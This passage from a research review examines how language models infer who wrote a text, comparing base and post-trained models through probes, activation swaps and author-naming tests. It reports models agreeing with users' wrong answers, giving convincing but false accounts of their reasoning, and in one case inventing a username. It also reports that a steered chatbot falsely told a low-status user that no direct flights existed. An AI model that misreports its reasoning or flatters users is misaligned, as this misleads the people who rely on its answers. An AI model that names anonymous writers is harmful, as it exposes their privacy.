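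Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. It was right every time for 93% of the comments by the accounts most familiar to it, but for only 0.4% of those by completely unfamiliar accounts. It gave the same name all five times for only a third of all the comments, and most changes were from one wrong name to another. Answers sampled from a posterior over authors would vary in a similar way, since nearly all the probability would be on one name for a familiar writer and spread in small amounts over many names for an unfamiliar one.

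### Why exposure should matter

If training rewards a model for knowing about authors, it should reward knowledge of prolific writers most. Suppose learning one person's habits saves 0.02 bits per token. That saves 200 bits over 10,000 tokens of their writing, and 40,000 bits over 2 million. Predicting their signature could save up to 20 more bits each time it appears, or up to 220,000 bits over 11,000 signed comments but only 200 over ten. A network with limited capacity should therefore learn about the most prolific writers first.

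Better models should then be able to name less prominent people. From davinci-002 to gpt-4-base, the probability of the right name rose more for Barnes than for Gwern, which fits this prediction. But this is weak support, because the probability for Gwern was already close to the maximum.

Exposure would also matter if a model had only memorised facts about people, such as who studies which problem, because it would still name well-known researchers more often than obscure ones. But accuracy on the volunteers' reviews dropped after paraphrasing, so memorised facts can't be the whole explanation for those results. Post-training may also have made the models better at answering such questions, although it is unlikely to have taught them the habits of hundreds of Reddit users.

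Researchers could test this more directly by training two base models that differ only in whether the corpus includes a certain blogger's signed posts, then giving both a new post by that blogger. If the argument is right, only the first model should be able to name the blogger, but both should estimate the blogger's age and education about equally well.

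## What comes from pretraining and what from later training

Most of the evidence fits the view that author inference is a by-product of pretraining, not something developers designed. Base models and their post-trained versions contain similar information about a text's origin and purpose, but post-training changes how well an assistant uses that information in its answers. However, researchers have rarely compared base and post-trained models on naming a specific author.

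### What counts as a by-product

A by-product here is a capability that lowers the training loss but that nobody labelled in the data or chose as a goal. Inferring who wrote a text is one example, and knowledge of grammar is another. A model predicts text better if it can find the subject of a sentence, and it learns to do this without anyone marking the subjects.

The claim that base models learn to infer authors from pretraining would fail if the ability appeared only after post-training. It would be weaker if developers had deliberately trained the models on user profiles or on texts labelled by author. Some researchers do train models to infer things about users. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for working out the intent behind a question and tailoring its answer to the user. Instruction-tuned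 models started with higher rewards, but base models given the same training almost caught up. Part of an assistant's skill at reading users would come from deliberate training if it were trained this way.

A small amount of labelled data can change how well a model distinguishes human from AI writing. Laubrock (2026, *Represented but misread*) fine-tuned the base model OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some runs added about 2,000 questions on whether a person or an AI had written a news text. With correct labels, these questions improved the model's answers about other newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages they made it rank human texts as more AI-like than AI ones. Developers of commercial assistants rarely publish their post-training data, so outsiders can't rule out that a few thousand such examples contributed to an assistant's performance on this task.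 Tests of base models largely avoid this problem.

Recent base models aren't completely free of the influence of later training, because their pretraining data include text by earlier assistants. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), OpenAI's davinci-002 was the last model in the paper's comparison trained without such data. Older models therefore give cleaner evidence of what comes from pretraining. One is RoBERTa, in which Lauscher and colleagues found information about writers' age and gender.

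### Base and post-trained versions of the same model

People usually give a base model a document to continue and an assistant a question in a chat format, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of training from the effect of format. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) tests a base Llama 3.1 8B with a plain prompt, the post-trained version with the same prompt, and the post-trained version with a chat prompt. The first two conditions differ only in post-training, and the last two differ only in prompt format.

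Researchers can also compare the models' activations without prompting them with a question. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) did this in *AuthBench*, using 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. They averaged the model's last-layer activations over all the tokens in each text. For each of 21,002 test texts, they ranked 21,808 candidate texts by how similar their averages were to the test text's. A search succeeded if at least one of the top five candidates was by the test text's author. The table also gives the AUC for judging whether two texts share an author.

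| Model | Successful searches, base | Successful searches, post-trained | AUC, base | AUC, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 24.7% | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 22.0% | 20.7% | 0.954 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.2% | 21.3% | 0.962 | 0.962 |

(Huang and colleagues also list a base version of Qwen3 4B, but the release they used appears to be post-trained, so the table leaves it out.)

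Post-training made almost no difference to these scores. It therefore neither added nor removed much of the information that this method detects.

A random ranking would succeed less than 0.05% of the time, because each author had only one or two texts among the candidates. A success rate of 25% therefore isn't evidence that the models know little about authors. The best of the 47 neural models, which its developers had trained specifically to compare texts, reached 25.8%. Text length also made a large difference. The base Llama 3.1 8B succeeded for 13.5% of texts with at most 10 tokens and for 54.3% of those with more than 500.

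The method also can't separate the author's habits from language, subject and genre, because it averages all the activations and the similarity measure isn't trained to emphasise some parts over others. Two people's posts about the same football match may look more alike than one person's posts about football and taxes. Such a comparison could also have missed the single sentiment unit in Radford's network, which a probe found easily. Huang and colleagues did no training for the task, so their scores measure how useful the unadjusted activations are, not how much a probe could extract from them.

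A high score doesn't prove that a model recognises style, because many of the different-author pairs are in different languages and are therefore easy to tell apart. Even a simple comparison of short character strings succeeded in 19.7% of searches.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a July 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, found that base models also contain information about what a writer wants. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. One message opens by suggesting that the sender is proud of it, the other asks for blunt criticism, and both end with the same words. Kwon trained a probe to tell the two intents apart, then tested it on messages with different opening phrases.

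The probe was right 99% of the time for the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as for the post-trained versions. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance. The base models had therefore learned something more general than a list of words that signal each intent.

The messages were synthetic, though, and in the test of base models the sender more or less stated the intent. Kwon also tested post-trained models on harder messages, where only the circumstances suggested what the sender wanted. For example, the object might be a birthday present for the sender's mother or a piece for a portfolio. Probes on six models were right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word classifier.

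Models are less accurate about how groups of people differ. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether models from seven families reproduced the direction of 141 differences between human groups. The base models got between 53.5% and 69.9% right, and only four were clearly above chance. Post-training clearly changed accuracy in one family, Llama 3.1, raising it by 16 percentage points. Two halves of the human sample agreed on 95% of the differences, so neither pretraining nor post-training had taught the models these differences accurately.

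None of these comparisons tests whether a model can name a writer. janus's test shows that one base model could, but the public can't access matching versions of GPT-4 from before and after each stage of post-training. The developers of OLMo 2 have published the model after every stage, along with its training data. Researchers could measure the probability the model gives to the right name at each stage and count how often that writer's work appears in the data.

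### What users report

Users often say that base models identify authors more readily than assistants do. One user gave GPT-4's base model a personal essay formatted as a blog post, and the model continued with a second post listing the supposed author's beliefs. The user held several unusual beliefs on the list but didn't think the essay had suggested them. The list also included beliefs the user didn't hold and omitted AI, the user's main interest at the time.

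The blogger dynomight asked ten AI assistants to name the author of an unpublished post. Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly, while five others guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. A commenter later gave the post to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, followed by the word "Author:", and it produced dynomight's name with several extra i's. Dynomight suspected that this spelling came from an old subscription form on the site. If the form appeared at the end of posts, it would have worked like a signature during training.

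These reports are anecdotes. People tried each model only a few times, and the assistants weren't post-trained versions of the base model. The prompts also differed. In a document, a name naturally follows "Author:", while an assistant can respond to a direct question in different ways.

Assistants can still name writers. Gwern reported easily getting ChatGPT-4o to identify him from a new comment, although the model sometimes hesitated to guess. The much larger test on unpublished peer reviews also used only assistants. If base models are better at this, post-training must make the information harder to get at in some cases without removing it completely.

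### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Post-training can hide the ability most simply by teaching a model to refuse. The LessWrong post *Truesight* suggests that models may have learned that it is rude to announce guesses about people's personal characteristics. Suppose a base model gives the right author a probability of 40% and another candidate 5%. If post-training makes the model refuse 95% of the time and changes nothing else, these probabilities fall to 2% and 0.25%, but the right author is still eight times as likely as the other. The post therefore proposes making models choose from fixed options, or reading the probabilities of the options directly.

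This works only if post-training leaves the order of the options unchanged. In a preliminary test, Laubrock asked four commercial assistants whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Two of the assistants, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages. None of the four labelled more than 16% of those messages as AI, whichever of five prompts he used.

The assistants' confidence ratings showed two different problems. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, but it answered "AI" too rarely, so a lower threshold for that answer would have improved its results. GPT-5.4-mini's AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34, which means that it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

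Laubrock then compared six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. He used the chat messages as well as newspaper and textbook passages, and read the models' probabilities for the answers "human" and "AI" directly. Probes on the models' activations separated human from AI text with a typical AUC of about 0.83 for the chat messages, 0.97 for the newspaper passages and over 0.99 for the textbook ones. The models' own answers were often close to chance or worse.

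Post-training made the answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons using the same plain prompt. The average drop was equivalent to about 0.10 of AUC for a model near chance. AUC fell from about 0.88 to 0.68 for Gemma 3 12B on textbook passages and from 0.40 to 0.24 for Qwen3 8B on newspaper passages, but rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for OLMo 2 7B on the chat messages. Where Laubrock could follow the training stage by stage, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

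In two models, he also swapped activations between the base version and the fine-tuned one. From the middle layers on, swapping them at the question after the text transferred the change in accuracy, but swapping them at the text itself did not. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly altered how the models used information about the text when answering. Showing the models 16 labelled examples usually helped, but the post-trained version still did worse than the base version in all five comparisons.

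The results depended heavily on prompt wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes, so the probes don't show that the networks had worked out anything difficult about the texts. Telling human writers from AIs may also be a special case, and the decline might not occur when a model has to tell one person from another.

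Kwon also found that a model can contain information about the sender's intent without acting on it. A probe could read the intent perfectly from the activations of post-trained Qwen2.5-3B. But when the sender wanted only recognition, 65% of the model's replies were consistent with this and the rest offered unrequested feedback. Altering the activations along a direction related to the intent raised this share to 98%. Three of the six models had this problem, while the other three mostly followed the sender's wishes without this change.

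Post-training can also hide an estimate of the author by giving the model a fixed style. A base model continues a text in the style it has inferred, so a researcher can learn about the estimate from the continuation, as the user with the personal essay did. An assistant usually answers in its own style, whoever wrote the prompt. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the range of human styles. An instruction-tuned model wrote some texts in nearly the same style, although the human originals varied. An assistant's writing may therefore reveal little about what it has inferred about the author, even if the estimate still exists.

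### How post-training can reveal information

Post-training can also bring out information that a base model has but doesn't give when asked. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly. The base versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B gave the words "True" and "False" a combined probability of 18% and 25%, respectively. Post-training corrected the answers of the models that had done badly.

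This is the opposite of what happened with human and AI texts, so post-training does not consistently widen or narrow the gap between what a model represents and what it answers. Post-training may also help models name authors, because assistants can reason before answering. Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning helped most with writers who were only slightly familiar to the model.

A better measurement method can also reveal more information without changing the model. Miralles-González and colleagues found that they could judge whether texts shared an author much better by using the probabilities a model gives to a text's own words than by asking models of similar size. Asking a base model and its later-trained version the same question may therefore mainly measure which one is better at answering questions.

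### From the writer of a document to the user

During pretraining, the model predicts every part of a document, and the next word usually has the same author as the words before it. But in a conversation with an assistant, the user writes the prompt and the assistant writes the reply. In supervised fine-tuning, developers often calculate the loss only on the assistant's words, as Laubrock did. Information about the user then lowers the loss only if it helps predict the reply.

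A model often benefits from estimating who is asking, because a good explanation of fractions for a ten-year-old differs from one for a teacher. Whoever wrote a pasted document can also matter. If a user pastes in a letter from their landlord and asks for help with a reply, the assistant has to work out what each of them wants and keep the two apart.

Post-training teaches models part of the distinction between the user and the model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies why models agree with users who state a wrong answer. The researchers couldn't give a base model their usual sentence, "I believe the answer is", because a base model has no stable convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model. With a different wording, they found that the mechanism behind the agreement already existed in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training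 strengthened it, more than doubling the effect of the ten strongest early attention heads, the components that carry information between positions.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes that could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations on role-played conversations. After the last message of each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence in the assistant's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activations at its final token as input to the probes.

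To test whether such information could affect replies, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. They then shifted the activations toward one group or another while the model answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 read the pairs of answers and correctly matched them to the groups for 28 to 30 of the 30 questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed that there were no direct flights when the researchers shifted its activations toward a user of low socioeconomic status.

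The researchers built these probes into a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates of the user during a conversation and lets the user change them. All the estimates start as "unknown". In a study, the 19 participants appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers.

The experiment shows that information about the user can change an assistant's answers, although the effect may be smaller in ordinary conversations because Chen and colleagues shifted the activations strongly and repeatedly throughout each reply. They tested only the post-trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ability to infer this information came from pretraining or later training. To find out what pretraining contributed, researchers could run the same conversations through the base version of Llama 2 13B and train new probes on its activations.

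### Why a model's stated reasons may be wrong

When an assistant names an author, it can also explain its choice, perhaps by pointing to long sentences or an interest in statistics. Chen and colleagues warn that language models are unreliable at describing how they reached an answer and often give convincing but false explanations.

A model's explanation for naming a particular author is more generated text, and training usually rewards it for looking reasonable, not for matching the calculation inside the network. If the attribution depends on hundreds of faint correlations, a short explanation can't list them all. Once the model has given a name, it can also draw on what it has learned about that person, so it might mention a columnist's well-known dry humour even if the text contains none. Reasoning written before the answer can also misrepresent the calculation if earlier activations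 already make one name more likely.

In one anecdote, ChatGPT-4o correctly identified Scott Alexander as the writer of a Reddit comment, but its long explanation of how it had recognised him included a username that didn't exist. A model can get the author right and still invent part of its explanation, and even a sensible explanation doesn't show that the model used the clues it mentions.

Laubrock compared the models' answers with 34 measured properties of the chat messages to see what the answers depended on. Most of the post-trained models tended to answer "AI" for messages with long words, many nouns and adjectives, and low readability, even though these properties were more typical of the human-written messages. Dashes and perfect capitalisation, which students had named as signs of AI writing, hardly affected the answers.

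A correlation of this kind can be misleading, because messages with long words may differ in other ways. A stronger test is to change only the clue given in the model's explanation, such as the spelling "colour", and see whether its answer becomes less probable. If it doesn't, either the model didn't use the spelling or the other clues were enough without it. To find out which, the researcher would have to change several clues together.
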